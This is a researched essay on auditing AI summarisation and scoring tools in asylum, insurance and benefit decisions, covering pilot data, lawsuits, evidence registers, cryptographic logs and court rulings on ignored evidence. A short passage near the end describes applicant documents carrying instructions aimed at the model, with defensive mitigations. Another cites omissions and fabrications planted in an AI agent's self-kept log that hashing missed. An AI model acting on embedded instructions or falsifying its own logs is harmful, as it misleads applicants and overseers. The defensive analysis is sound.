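The Home Office's Asylum Case Summarisation tool condenses asylum interview transcripts, which can run to 50 pages or more, into a short document for the caseworker. The department tested it in two eight-week phases in 2024 and published the results in *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025). Caseworkers recorded their own review times, and those who had summaries reviewed transcripts 23 minutes faster on average than a comparison group. This was a saving of 32%, which implies about 49 minutes per transcript instead of 72.

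Specialists read every summary before caseworkers could use it and removed the 9% that were inaccurate or incomplete. Quality reviewers later approved similar proportions of decisions in both groups, and the Home Office concluded that the tool had neither improved nor harmed decisions. But because caseworkers never saw the rejected summaries, the pilot could not show how those would have affected decisions. None of the caseworkers interviewed thought a summary had influenced a decision, but this is weak evidence because people who trust software too much are unlikely to notice that they do.

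The summaries did not show where in the transcript each fact came from. The designers left these references out to keep the pilot technically simple. A caseworker who doubted a sentence therefore had to search the transcript for its source, and this kind of difficult checking encourages automation bias. About six of the 26 caseworkers who replied to a survey (23%) said they were not fully confident in the summaries.

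The tool went into general use in April 2026. Over the next few months, Home Office specialists checked 203 summaries and failed 45 (22%), according to EIN's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*. They gave 56 summaries a second review and failed 30. Open Rights Group, which collected the figures, estimated that the department handled about 70,000 cases in that time, so the specialists checked roughly 0.3%.

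If the 203 summaries were a random sample, the true failure rate would probably be between 17% and 28%, well above the pilot's 9%. But the two rates can't safely be compared, because the specialists used a different standard. The pilot rejected summaries that were inaccurate or incomplete. In live use, a summary fails if specialists find that it doesn't help them get to know the case or give it a low score for consistency, according to a Home Office reply quoted in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026).

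The government says caseworkers make the decisions. Parallel Parliament's *Asylum* (2026) records that Alex Norris, then the responsible minister, told Parliament that the tool could not be used to decide a claim and that caseworkers had to read all the evidence first. He added that quality checks assess whether officials considered every document submitted in support of a claim. In October 2026 a spokesperson repeated that trained caseworkers decide, according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026). By then, the borders inspector had asked Open Rights Group for information about the tools while choosing topics for the next year's inspections.

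A duty to read everything is hard to reconcile with the time saved. Illingworth pointed out that the 23 minutes were time for reviewing the transcript, and argued that the tool saves time only to the extent that the summary replaces that review. But some caseworkers used the summary to refresh their memory, and already knowing the outline may have helped them read a long transcript faster. The pilot did not record which pages they read, so its data cannot show which explanation is right.

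Caseworkers also have reasons to hurry. The borders inspector's report, Tuckett's *An inspection of asylum casework* (June 2026), found that managers had concentrated on productivity, with little or no equivalent emphasis on quality. The core decision-making units had missed their quality targets for more than two years. EIN reported that staff turnover was 42.2% a year and that those who left had typically stayed only about 11 months. A caseworker with a few months' experience may find it harder to notice that a summary has left out something important.

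### Whether software can read on an official's behalf

In March 2026, the campaign group Open Rights Group published *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government*, a legal opinion it had commissioned from three barristers, who examined the Home Office's tools. The barristers argued that caseworkers must themselves consider all relevant material, including what the applicant said at interview. It is therefore not enough for a tool to have processed a fact. If the tool's summary omits that fact and the caseworker relies on the summary instead of the transcript, nobody with the power to decide has considered it.

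The barristers accepted that a caseworker may use a summary if she also properly considers the whole transcript. Whether a particular decision is lawful would then depend on what she read. Their opinion is an argument, not a ruling, and they had to rely on public information about how caseworkers use the tools.

An English case about ministers supports part of the argument. In *R (National Association of Health Stores) v Department of Health* (2005), traders challenged a ban on kava-kava, a herbal product that regulators associated with liver damage. They complained that officials had not properly told the minister about an expert's opposition to the ban. The government replied that it was enough for the officials to know. In the Court of Appeal, Lord Justice Sedley disagreed, holding that a minister who knows nothing about a matter cannot lawfully decide it just because someone in the department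 knows all about it.

Sedley drew on *Peko-Wallsend*, where the minister's brief left out the uranium deposit. As in the Australian cases, the minister in the traders' case could rely on a summary that included everything the law required him to consider. The traders lost because the law did not require him to consider the missing information.

If an official's knowledge does not count as the minister's, a fact that only a language model has processed probably does not count as a caseworker's knowledge. But the rule about summaries also helps the Home Office. The barristers' demand that caseworkers examine the whole transcript goes further. They justified it by the danger to asylum seekers wrongly sent home, which leads courts to examine these decisions especially closely. The Home Office's own rule that caseworkers must read everything makes the demand easier to defend.

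They also argued that fairness requires the Home Office to tell applicants about the tool and show them the summaries. Applicants can already get the transcript and recording of their interview. The Home Office said it did not tell them about the summary because the tool was an additional aid and caseworkers still had to review the full transcript. But disclosure would also help catch omissions, because the applicant is the person most likely to notice them.

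### Counting the facts that a summary loses

Suppose an applicant, Mr C, describes his arrest six years ago for most of a 50-page interview. On page 31 he mentions that police went to his brother's home last month and asked where Mr C was. The tool writes a 20-sentence summary. Every sentence is true, but the summary omits the visit, which is the best evidence that he is still in danger.

Checking the 20 sentences against the transcript would give this summary an accuracy score of 100%. Most accuracy scores check the summary against the source in this way, so they miss omitted facts. It is better to check whether each fact in the transcript appears in the summary, but an average can still hide the loss of a decisive fact, as it can with retrieval. A summary that kept 95 of 100 facts would score 95%, whether the missing facts included the police visit or only the colour of a car.

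An auditor can measure the important omissions by adapting the earlier test of retrieval, in which clinicians marked the decisive passages:

1. Draw a random sample of files, with extra long ones so that there are enough to analyse separately.
2. Have two experts who have not seen the summaries mark the facts that could decide each case.
3. Have the experts settle their disagreements and fix the list.
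4. Ask someone else to record whether each fact appears correctly in the summary, appears in a weaker form, or is missing.
5. Count the losses by fact and by file.

The last step matters because a low rate of loss can affect many people. Suppose the experts mark three decisive facts in each of 100 files, and the summaries preserve 270 of the 300, or 90%. If the losses fall at random, the chance that a summary keeps all three facts is 0.9³, or about 73%. About 27 of the 100 applicants would then have a summary that lacked at least one decisive fact.

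The auditor should also count facts that help the applicant separately from those that hurt the claim. If the 300 facts are split evenly between the two types, and the summaries omit 24 helpful facts and six harmful ones, the summaries make claims look weaker than they are. The overall retention rate of 90% would conceal this. Experienced caseworkers should summarise some of the same files for comparison, because they also leave things out and might lose more decisive facts than the tool does.

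The Home Office's figures are not enough to answer these questions. The pilot's 9% figure combined inaccurate summaries with incomplete ones, and in June 2026 the UK's Information Commissioner let the department withhold further information about the evaluation (ICO, *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)*, 2026). The form that specialists have used since the rollout includes a relevance score, which covers whether the summary left out the most important facts. But Illingworth reported that a poor relevance score cannot make a summary fail. Mr C's summary could therefore get the lowest relevance score and still pass, so the 22% failure rate is weak evidence about omissions.

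Caseworkers can report bad summaries to a dedicated inbox, which received seven reports in four months. The small number of reports is poor evidence that omissions are rare, because a caseworker who has read only the summary cannot tell what it left out.

### Testing the official

An omission does little harm if the official reads the original and notices it. An auditor has four ways to test whether officials do this, although officials and managers can game each of them.

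#### Which documents she opened

A log of opened documents is most useful when it shows that an official did not open something. If the log is complete and nobody gave her a paper copy, she cannot have read a letter she never opened. A record that she opened the letter is weaker evidence that she read it, because she may have closed it at once. An official who knows about the log can click on every document before signing, and an agency could program the software to open them all automatically. A log of which pages appeared on the screen, and for how long, is harder to fake.

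A minister said that the Home Office records every question officials put to its policy-search tool, according to Parallel Parliament. An auditor could use those records to find out what a caseworker asked, but not whether she read the country report behind the answer.

Experiments suggest that people often don't open sources. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study in which participants clicked on at least one source only 22–28% of the time. Warren and colleagues placed the evidence in the same window as the AI's verdict and asked 208 people to decide whether to accept the verdict. Participants rated the evidence the most useful information they had. They used it less often when the system also gave a written explanation, which suggests that a fluent summary could discourage officials from opening the original.

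The researchers had first asked people whether a claim was true, with no time limit. In those sessions, people often concentrated on the evidence and ignored the AI. The researchers then asked whether to use the AI's prediction instead, and allowed five minutes for each claim. Only a few people took part in these trials, but the change gives auditors reason to worry that an official who reads carefully in a relaxed test may not do so with a full caseload.

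#### How long she spent

Comparing how long the same official spends on short and long files is better than setting a fixed minimum time per file, which would be unfair to fast readers. If she spends 15 minutes on a 10-page file and 16 minutes on a 60-page file, she can't have read the extra 50 pages closely. If each additional page adds about a minute, she probably read them.

The simplest way to game this test is to leave a long document open during lunch. Software can stop counting time when nobody touches the keyboard or mouse, but an official can still scroll through pages without reading them. The auditor also needs to allow for earlier work on the case, because a caseworker who conducted an interview may need less time to read the transcript.

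#### How often she disagreed

The override rate is the share of cases in which an official departs from the software's recommendation. An official who accepts 2,000 recommendations in a row may be signing automatically, or the software may be right every time. Where the rules ban overrides, as in Australian home care, a rate of zero doesn't show how carefully anyone read the file.

To tell these explanations apart, experts can identify past cases where the free-text evidence should have changed the result. An attentive official should override the software much more often in those cases than in others. Managers could meet a simple target, such as overriding 5% of recommendations, by encouraging officials to make changes that have no practical effect.

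A high override rate can also be a bad sign. Kazim and Tomlinson described a study of Kentucky bail decisions in which judges were more likely to replace the software's recommendation with harsher conditions for Black defendants than for similar white defendants. The auditor should check whether overrides are harsher or more lenient than the recommendations, and whom they affect.

#### Whether she notices a planted contradiction

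A seeded file is a test case that the auditor adds to an official's ordinary work. Airports similarly test baggage screeners by inserting images of weapons into X-ray scans. In a seeded version of Ms A's case, the form score is 46 and the summary mentions only "reduced mobility", but the neurologist's letter reports nightly falls and two broken bones. An official who reads the letter should question the score.

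The auditor also needs control files, in which the letter agrees with the summary, to measure how often officials raise concerns when there is no contradiction. Suppose officials raise a concern about 12 of 40 contradictory files (30%) and 2 of 40 controls (5%). Some of the 12 concerns may have been guesses, since officials also raised concerns about controls. The agency could not reasonably claim that its officials reliably catch what the summaries miss.

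This is the strongest of the four tests because it checks whether the text affects what the official does. Officials can defeat it by learning to recognise the test files from invented names or missing case histories, and managers can defeat it by giving the files to their most careful staff. Both are harder if the agency builds the files from old cases with the personal details changed and assigns them at random. Officials could also flag every file, but the controls would reveal that. The agency should tell staff in advance that it uses such tests, and make sure that no decision on a test file is sent out.

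### American health insurance

Court cases in the United States also concern whether people or software decide. Many members of Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older people, get their cover from private insurers through Medicare Advantage plans. The largest of these insurers, UnitedHealth, faces a lawsuit over nH Predict, a program that predicts how many days of care a patient will need by comparing them with about six million others.

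The families of former patients filed the suit, *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, in a federal court in Minnesota in November 2023. Lokken, who was 91, had broken his leg and ankle. UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped. His family alleges that the algorithm caused the cutoff, and they paid for nearly a year of care until he died, according to Potter (2026) in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*. UnitedHealth has said that staff use the algorithm as a guide and that it does not make coverage decisions.

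The company's internal documents are more informative about human judgment than the signatures on its denials. Potter wrote that naviHealth, the subsidiary that built the tool, set a 2023 target of keeping patients' stays within 1% of the predicted number of days, and that employees who missed it risked discipline. If staff worked under that target, a low override rate would be weak evidence that they agreed with the predictions.

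News reports often give nH Predict an error rate of 90%. The figure comes from the complaint, which alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appealed and that they won about 90% of their appeals. At those rates, 10,000 denials would lead to 20 appeals and 18 reversals. Nobody would know how many of the other 9,980 denials were wrong, and patients with strong cases may be more likely to appeal. Reversals are also common across Medicare Advantage. In 2023, its insurers refused 3.2 million requests to approve treatment in advance. Patients or their doctors appealed about 12% of those refusals and won more than 80% of the appeals.

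In February 2025 the judge dismissed several claims against UnitedHealth but let those for breach of contract and breach of good faith continue. The families argue that the insurer's policy documents promised that doctors and clinical staff would make decisions. By late September 2026 UnitedHealth had been forced to hand over internal information. These rulings let the families try to prove their case, but they do not establish that the algorithm decided anyone's care.

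Humana, another insurer that used nH Predict, faces a similar suit. Cigna is defending one over a different system, PxDx. The complaint alleges that Cigna's doctors used PxDx to refuse claims in batches, about one a second. If the court finds that this happened, the auditor will hardly need to compare review time with file length, since nobody can read a medical record in a second.

In January 2026, Medicare began using AI to review some requests for treatment in six states. The programme, Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR), requires prior authorisation (approval before treatment) for certain services. The government has said that licensed clinicians, not software, make the final decision to refuse a request. The companies that run the reviews receive a share of the money they save Medicare, which gives them a reason to prefer refusals.

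The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, sued the government in March 2026 for records about WISeR. It published one set in September and more than 800 further pages in October. In *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment* (2026), Cohen and Guariglia wrote that the earlier records showed delays, refusals of care, operational chaos and reports of harm to patients. This is EFF's reading of the documents, not a finding by a court or an auditor. Delays and refusals do not show whether clinicians read the medical notes. To establish that, an auditor would need to know which records the clinicians opened before each refusal and how often they rejected the software's advice.

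## Building a system that must deal with every item of evidence

An agency can design its software so that no decision goes out until someone has dealt with each claim on record. The software can also determine the result by applying a fixed rule to the recorded facts, and make later changes to the record detectable. No design can guarantee that the recorded facts match the applicant's letter, or that an official who rejected a claim had a good reason.

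### The evidence register

An evidence register is a record that lists every submitted item and states how the agency dealt with it. It works in four steps:

1. At intake, the software gives each document an identifier and stores the original.
2. A person or a language model lists each factual claim in the document, with a link to the passage that contains it.
3. An official marks each claim as accepted, rejected with a reason, or irrelevant with a reason.
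4. The software refuses to issue a decision while any claim is unmarked.

Part of Ms A's register might look like this, where D2 is her neurologist's letter:

| Claim | Passage | Mark and reason | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| She walks with a stick | D2, paragraph 1 | Accepted | None, because the form already counts it |
| She falls at night about twice a month | D2, paragraph 2 | Accepted | The form has no field for it, so the case goes to a reviewing official |
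| Nobody helps her at home | D2, paragraph 3 | Rejected: the care provider's records show weekday visits | None |
| The clinic has too few parking spaces | D2, paragraph 4 | Irrelevant: it has no bearing on care at home | None |

The register is needed for cases like the one in the second row. An accepted fact that fits no field can't change a formula's result, so the software has to send the case to an official with legal power to change the level. That official can ask clinicians how many points the falls are worth, set the level accordingly and tell Ms A why. In Australian home care under the override ban, there would have been no such official to send her case to.

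Asylum officials already sort claims in a similar way. A checklist from UNHCR, the UN refugee agency, has them consider which important facts to accept, which to reject and which remain in doubt, and then whether to give the applicant the benefit of the doubt. A register also needs a rule for doubtful claims, or officials may reject everything they cannot confirm. The checklist also lets applicants submit evidence until the decision. In a register, a late letter would add unmarked claims, which would hold up the decision until someone read the letter.

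The weak point is the second step, because the software can only require marks for claims that someone has listed. If the extraction misses Ms A's falls, the register will look complete without them. Automatic checks for such omissions are still poor. *COVERAGE-TRACE* changes a fact in the source and measures how far this lowers the probability a language model assigns to the existing summary. The probability should fall further if the summary includes the fact. Given one summary with an omission and one without, the method ranked them correctly 76% to 83% of the time, depending on the model. After the researchers subtracted the effect of rewording alone, that fell to about 60%, compared with 50% for guessing.

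A simpler safeguard is to have the software highlight every sentence in the letter that no claim refers to. An official then has to add a claim or confirm that the sentence contains none. The agency can also send the list of claims to the applicant before it decides.

The register's main drawback is that it takes staff time. If a file contains 20 claims and each takes 30 seconds to mark, the register adds 10 minutes to the case. A language model could suggest the marks, but officials might then approve them without reading. The rule against issuing a decision also causes delay, so an agency that handles urgent cases would need to make interim payments.

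### When officials just fill in the boxes

Officials with too many cases may mark every claim "irrelevant: does not affect the outcome". Brandes (2026), in *Record Sufficiency*, examined how much of this kind of failure software can detect. Brandes made 164 versions of three invented decision records, with one defect in each version. An ordinary format check rejected the 51 versions that lacked a required section and accepted the other 113. It also accepted a record in which all 19 fields that should have explained the decision were blank. Stricter checks caught all 164 defects, but this was expected because Brandes designed the checks and the defects together. The stricter checks still accepted a record that falsely described a disputed decision as unanimous.

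Real records have similar problems. EU law requires online platforms to give reasons when they restrict someone's content, but in 18 of 25 published statements that Brandes examined, no free text explained why the content fell under the rule. One platform had entered the French word for "empty" in a required field. The sample is small, and a language model graded it with Brandes checking the grades, but it shows that platforms can fill in a required field without answering the question.

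An agency can detect some box-ticking by comparing cases. Brandes found that sample records from five unrelated fields all described the route of appeal in identical words, which nobody could have noticed from one record. An auditor could search a register for reasons that recur word for word in hundreds of cases, then compare a sample of those cases with the original letters.

The register should also store the result before and after each mark. *Contestable Agents for Data Governance* (2026) includes a sample record for diagnosing faulty equipment. After a reviewer rejected one argument for a sensor fault and added evidence against it, the score for that diagnosis fell from 0.91 to −1.02, while the other diagnosis stayed at 0.84. If an agency's records showed that officials had accepted 500 claims with no field and never changed a result, an auditor would have good reason to investigate.

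Even a badly reasoned entry gives the applicant something to challenge, as a specific reason in a decision letter does. If an official rejects the evidence of Ms A's falls because the neurologist "does not say how often", she can point to the linked passage, where the neurologist states how often she falls.

### Separating reading from combining

A language model that receives a whole file and returns a score both interprets the documents and decides what they show together. In *Split the Labor*, Wu (2026) proposed separating these tasks. A model reads each document and returns a conclusion, a grade for how reliable the reading is, a reason and the source. A fixed rule then combines these results and can return "no conclusion" if the evidence is too weak.

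Wu tested the reading half on a company's records, where the task was to identify why past cases had ended as they did.

| Method | Share of reported reasons that were correct | Share of correct reasons found |
|---|---|---|
| All documents at once | 65% | 61% |
| One document at a time, with earlier ones as context | 82% | 46% |
| The same, with the commonest reason as a fallback | 77% | 55% |

The first and third methods tied at 0.614 on a measure that combines both kinds of error. With only 33 cases, the other differences could be due to chance. For a register, missing a claim is usually worse than listing a doubtful one that an official can reject, so these results do not favour reading documents separately. The clearer benefit of separate reading is that every conclusion comes with its source.

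Reading each document separately can also miss a danger that is apparent only from two documents together. If Mr B's daughter had described giving him insulin in one letter and her move abroad in another, the system might have recorded both facts without connecting them. Giving the model the earlier documents as context reduces this risk.

The combining rule can introduce its own errors. Many systems add points for each source that supports a conclusion and accept it above a fixed total. Wu showed that the standard of proof then falls as the number of sources rises. Suppose an agency asks several carers whether an applicant falls at night. Before they reply, it thinks there is a 20% chance that she does, which is odds of 0.25. If she does fall, each carer reports it with probability 0.9, and if she doesn't, each mistakenly reports it with probability 0.2. When k of n carers report falls,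 and each replies independently, the odds become

0.25 × (0.9/0.2)ᵏ × (0.1/0.8)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

If two of three carers report falls, the probability is 39%. If two of six do, it is about 0.1%, because four carers who should have noticed falls did not. A rule that requires two supporting reports treats both cases the same.

Wu's remedy is to count a source's silence about a fact as evidence against it, but only if the source was asked about it. If a dentist was not asked about falls, a letter that does not mention them is no evidence that the person has not fallen. Wu also proposed giving less weight to sources with a common origin, such as a family doctor's letter that repeats the neurologist's. Wu derived these corrections mathematically but did not test them, and the system that produced the results still adds up points that someone chose by hand.

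### VERDICT and the limits of its guarantee

VERDICT, the system introduced in *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales*, takes the final decision away from the language model altogether. It decides whether patients qualify for clinical trials:

1. A language model turns the trial's criteria into logical conditions, such as "age is at least 18".
2. It looks for evidence on each condition in the patient's record. It marks the value as observed, supplied by a stated policy because the record doesn't mention it, or unresolved.
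3. A solver, a program that works out whether a set of conditions can all be true together, produces the decision.
4. The solver then finds the pivotal conditions, a smallest set of facts whose change would reverse the decision.

The researchers proved that changing the pivotal conditions in the logical version of the case always reverses the decision. Their proof does not cover the language model's translation of the text into that version.

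Suppose the home-care rules gave five points for falls at night, and the model misread the neurologist's letter and recorded "falls at night: no". The solver would correctly add up 46 points, place Ms A in Level 3 and identify the falls as pivotal. Changing "no" to "yes" would give 51 points and Level 4, as the theorem guarantees. But the neurologist's letter already reports the falls, so Ms A would receive the wrong level, backed by a logically correct derivation. The researchers warn that people may trust such a derivation too much and check the extracted evidence less carefully.

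The researchers also tested the full VERDICT system with the record-editing test described earlier. Its decision changed in 84% of cases, compared with 65% for the best system that relied on a language model alone. A clinician judged only 7 of 15 sampled edits to VERDICT's cases valid. After adjusting for this, the researchers estimated the rate of changed decisions at 81%, with a confidence interval from 56% to 95%.

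A separate audit by a language model found that VERDICT had translated 94% of 348 trial criteria correctly. Its mistakes included mishandling negatives and, in some trials, reducing a range such as "aged 18 to 65" to "at least 18". Translation errors changed 10 of 363 decisions, about 3%. The rate might be higher on real files, because the test records were artificial and typically about 140 words long.

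Once the facts are in logical form, the solver always follows the policy for missing information. When the researchers gave language models that policy explicitly, and even applied it to each condition for them, the models' final decisions still matched it only 71% to 81% of the time.

VERDICT looks only for evidence about conditions in the rules. If the rules don't mention falls at night, it won't look for them in Ms A's letter, and its derivation won't show that anything is missing. A register avoids this by starting from the letter. An agency could use both, sending claims that match a condition to the solver and the rest to an official.

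### Proving what the software received

A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file. Changing one character of Ms A's letter would change the hash. If the agency signs a receipt containing the hash when the letter arrives, Ms A can later prove which text it received.

Hashes can also protect the register. In a tamper-evident log, each entry's hash depends on its own content and the previous entry's hash:

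hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, rᵢ)

where rᵢ is the new entry and H is the hash function. Altering an old entry changes every hash after it. The agency could recalculate them all, so it should regularly give the latest hash to an outsider, such as an ombudsman. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) points out that a log whose integrity depends on trusting its operator is inadequate when the operator is a party to the dispute.

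Such logs add little delay. Beshane (2026), in *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System*, built one that took about 0.14 milliseconds to record a decision and issue a receipt, or 16 milliseconds if it waited until the entry was safely on disk. The wait prevents a crash from erasing an entry after the applicant has her receipt. Sealing 100,000 records together took 97 milliseconds. Checking a log also requires little data. According to *Right to History* (2026), a proof about a log of 80 million events needs only 3 kilobytes.

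Privacy need not be a serious obstacle. *Mandato* (2026) describes a log that stores hashes in place of sensitive details, and the agency can reveal the details later if a dispute requires it. Beshane cautions that a hash does not hide a value that is easy to guess. Someone could hash "yes" and "no" and see which one matches.

Hashing a log can reveal later tampering, but not an entry that was never made. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers introduced 28 omissions and fabrications into the log that an AI agent's software kept about itself. Hashing that log exposed none of them, while a separate log kept outside the software exposed all 28. Ms A's receipt works like a small outside log, because the agency cannot take it from her.

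#### Proofs of computation

None of this proves that the model processed the letter, but a zero-knowledge proof can. *NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) describes one that lets an outsider check that a provider ran the advertised model on a committed input, without learning the model's internal settings. A supplier could provide this proof without revealing its trade secrets.

These proofs are quick to check but can be slow to produce. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) lists a proving time of 803 seconds for one pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens on one graphics processor. A language model normally makes a pass for every token it writes, and *DiFR* (2025) estimates that proving a 2,000-token answer this way would take about 18 days. A system that only produces a score may need a single pass.

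Newer methods prove a whole answer at once. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) reached 174 tokens a minute for GPT-2 and 86 for a small version of Gemma 3, with checks that took 1 to 3.7 seconds. Spreading the work over several machines raised the speed to as much as 1,855 tokens a minute. Xia and colleagues also list a figure from the company Attestable of 53 tokens a second for a model with 31 billion parameters, which would be fast enough for many agencies.

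Faster checks are available. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) compares a full proof for a 7-billion-parameter model, which took 388 seconds, with a method that examines selected paths through the model's calculations. The second method took milliseconds, but its proofs were about 3.4 megabytes, compared with 183 kilobytes for the full proof.

Even a perfect proof shows only that the model received the evidence. A model that ignored every letter would still produce a valid proof that it had run on Ms A's form and letter and returned 46.

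Proofs could still make tests of weight more trustworthy. The agency could run Ms A's file with her letter, with placebo text and with no letter, and supply a proof for each run. An auditor without access to the model could then confirm that the agency had used the same model each time and had not substituted one that would do better on the test. At 803 seconds a run, proving all 150 runs from the earlier test would take about 33 hours on one processor. The proofs would also have to cover any random choices, since otherwise the agency could repeat runs until it got the scores it wanted.

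### Who gains from free text, and who can abuse it

Free-text evidence favours people who write well, have attentive doctors or can pay for reports. A register reduces the advantage of good writing because officials mark short statements of fact instead of responding to the prose. Some advantage remains because claims are easier to extract from a clear letter, so an agency still needs tests that change only the style.

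Unequal access to evidence is harder to correct. The VERDICT researchers warn that treating a criterion as unmet when the relevant fact is unrecorded would disadvantage patients with sparse records, and that how complete a record is depends partly on language, insurance and continuity of care. They did not measure this effect, but missing information was behind 31 of the 59 decisions in which VERDICT disagreed with the reference answers, so the choice of policy matters. An agency can help by asking the applicant or her doctor for evidence before it rejects a claim for lack of proof, and by paying for a report when one could change the result. It should also avoid rules that simply count supporting documents, since those favor people who can afford more of them.

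Submitted text can also contain instructions aimed at the model. A language model receives both the agency's instructions and the applicant's documents as text, so it may act on a sentence in a document as if the agency had written it. Separating reading from combining limits the damage, because a reading model that can only list claims with links to passages has no direct control over the result. It might still list a false claim, but an official who follows the link can see that the passage doesn't support it. Software can flag text that seems to address the model, but an innocent letter might trigger the flag, so a person should check it before anyone draws a conclusion.

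Applicants can manipulate the content of evidence too. A rejected applicant who sees a list of pivotal conditions knows exactly what a new document would have to report. The VERDICT paper recommends reviewing cases in which someone later amends the parts of the record covered by those conditions. The list also helps honest applicants correct mistakes, so withholding it would be a poor solution.

A score based only on set questions avoids several of these problems, because prose and hidden instructions don't affect it. But people can exaggerate on a form as well as in a letter, and people whose needs differ in ways the questions miss get the same score, as in Australian home care.

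An agency can keep most of that consistency by using the score as the default and departing from it only for an accepted claim that no field covers. It could publish the points that officials give for such claims, so that later officials treat similar facts alike. The register would also show which facts come up often. If 300 of 10,000 applicants send letters about falls at night, the agency should add a question about them to the form, so that people who fall at night but have no neurologist to write for them also get the points.

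## How courts decide that evidence was ignored

If Ms A asks for judicial review, the court will probably not hear from the official who signed her decision, and it can't question a model. Judges therefore have to infer from the reasons, the timing and the documents whether anyone considered the evidence.

### Reasons that omit the main evidence

Canadian lawyers often cite *Cepeda-Gutierrez v Canada* (1998). A refugee board had rejected a claim after finding that the claimants could live safely within Mexico, but its reasons did not mention a relevant psychologist's report. Justice Evans inferred that the board had made its finding without regard to the report, and he set the decision aside. Meurrens on Immigration's *Considering the Evidence in its Entirety* quotes his explanation that courts draw this inference more readily when the omitted evidence is important. If that evidence squarely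 contradicts the agency's finding, a general statement that the agency considered everything is not enough.

A more recent example is *Ryahi*, decided by Canada's Federal Court (2025). Ms Ryahi, a hair transplant technician in Iran, wanted to take her son to Canada for a month to visit her husband. Her application named her mother and brother, who were her remaining ties to Iran. An officer refused the visas because she had family in Canada. The officer wrote that this followed from "weighing the factors", but did not mention anyone in Iran. Justice Zinn accepted that her ties to Canada might be stronger than her ties to Iran, but nothing showed that the officer had compared them. He ordered a different officer to decide again.

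Ms A would have a similar argument if her decision letter discussed her mobility answers in detail but left out her falls at night. If the letter described the falls accurately, this argument would fail, even if a language model had added the description after the scoring.

### Documents that an officer would not discuss

Sometimes the record shows that an official received the documents and refused to engage with them. Next Alutech, a Canadian company that makes and installs metal cladding, applied in August 2024 to hire foreign workers and had to show that it could pay them. Its tax forms showed a loss for 2023, so an officer asked for a bank letter confirming that it could. The bank declined to write one because of possible legal consequences. The company sent bank statements, invoices and a list of what its customers owed, and asked the officer to consider these instead. She confirmed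 that she had received the documents but did not comment on them, and again demanded the letter. Three days later she refused the applications.

The Federal Court (2026) quashed the refusals in February and sent the applications to a different decision-maker. The regulations required officers to base their assessment on any information the employer provided, and the bank's letter was optional. The officer had fettered her discretion by insisting on the letter. Khan (2026) reported the ruling in March in *Court grants judicial review of rejected LMIA applications*.

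The government's lawyer went through the documents in court and explained why they gave an incomplete picture of the company's finances. Justice Whyte Nowak thought this was a reasoned basis for finding the documents insufficient, but the reasoning came from the lawyer, not the officer. An agency could lose in the same way if it never looked at Ms A's letter and then hired a neurologist to testify that her falls deserved no points.

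### Seven hundred pages in 43 minutes

In the Federal Court of Australia's *Carrascalao v Minister for Immigration and Border Protection* (2017), two men proved from the timing of a minister's decisions that he could not have considered their cases properly. The minister had cancelled their visas, partly over their links to motorcycle gangs. At 4:15 pm on 14 December 2016, the court set those decisions aside and ordered the men's immediate release. The department wanted new decisions before it had to let them go. It emailed the two men's files, about 700 pages in total, to the minister's office at 7:37 pm and 7:43 pm. The minister cancelled the visas again at 8:18 pm and 8:25 pm, while both men were still in detention.

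The judges allowed five minutes to print each file and calculated that he had at most 43 minutes for both, or less than four seconds a page. He argued that he could rely on the department's summaries and that he knew the cases from his earlier decisions. The judges accepted that both points could help him, but he had last decided the cases seven or eight months before. The summaries and draft reasons alone came to 41 pages, and he also had to decide whether to look at the attachments.

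He signed the draft reasons unchanged. They contained many statements that he had "considered" or "noted" something, and ended with one that he had given full consideration to all the information. The judges held that he might have believed this but had too little time for it to be true. They were more confident in this inference because neither he nor his chief of staff gave evidence. They set both decisions aside and ordered the men's release.

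The judges stressed that applicants have to prove such a failure with clear evidence. These applicants had emails and text messages that showed when events happened, to the minute. The government produced some of those messages only because the chief justice wanted to know why it had not released the men. Few applicants will have records this good. In 2020 the Federal Court of Australia dismissed a challenge to another cancellation, on which the minister had spent about an hour.

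The two men also argued that the minister had ignored their lawyers' submissions, but lost on that point. Mr Carrascalao's submissions were short, and the department had summarised them, so he couldn't prove that the minister had merely acknowledged them without really considering them. Mr Taulahi's lawyer had emailed submissions at 6:12 pm to addresses that included a mailbox staff checked only in business hours, and nobody involved in the decision saw them until the next day. The judges held that the minister had no duty to consider them, since he had not invited submissions and the law gave Mr Taulahi no right to be heard before the decision. An applicant who does have that right would be in a stronger position, but should still check that her letter has reached the right office.

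Decision time can help show whether a person read the evidence, but not whether a language model used it, because a model can process 700 pages in far less than 43 minutes.

### The presumption that the official considered everything

Canadian courts presume that a decision-maker considered all the evidence on file, and the applicant has to prove otherwise. Several applicants have argued that this presumption should not apply when officers use Chinook, a Microsoft Excel tool that the immigration department (IRCC) developed in 2018. Chinook displays information from many applications in a spreadsheet and offers ready-made reasons for refusal that officers can adapt. According to IRCC's *OLLO — Chinook Development and Implementation in Decision-Making* (2022), Chinook contains no AI or decision-making algorithms, and a 2020 study found that it made processing 18–30% more efficient. Meurrens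 on Immigration reported that when officers open Chinook, they see a message that it does not replace reviewing documents.

The department chose *Ocran*, a 2022 Federal Court decision, as a test case. Ms Ocran, from Ghana, wanted to study business in Calgary, and her uncle had offered to pay for everything. He had about $25,000 in cash and $90,000 in a registered investment account. An officer refused her application, finding that the funds did not appear sufficient or available. She argued that the officer could not have read her uncle's documents. Justice Little upheld the refusal, finding that the officer could weigh her uncle's support against her own lack of assets. The officer had also failed to explain why her study plan was unreasonable, but Justice Little did not consider this omission central enough to set the decision aside.

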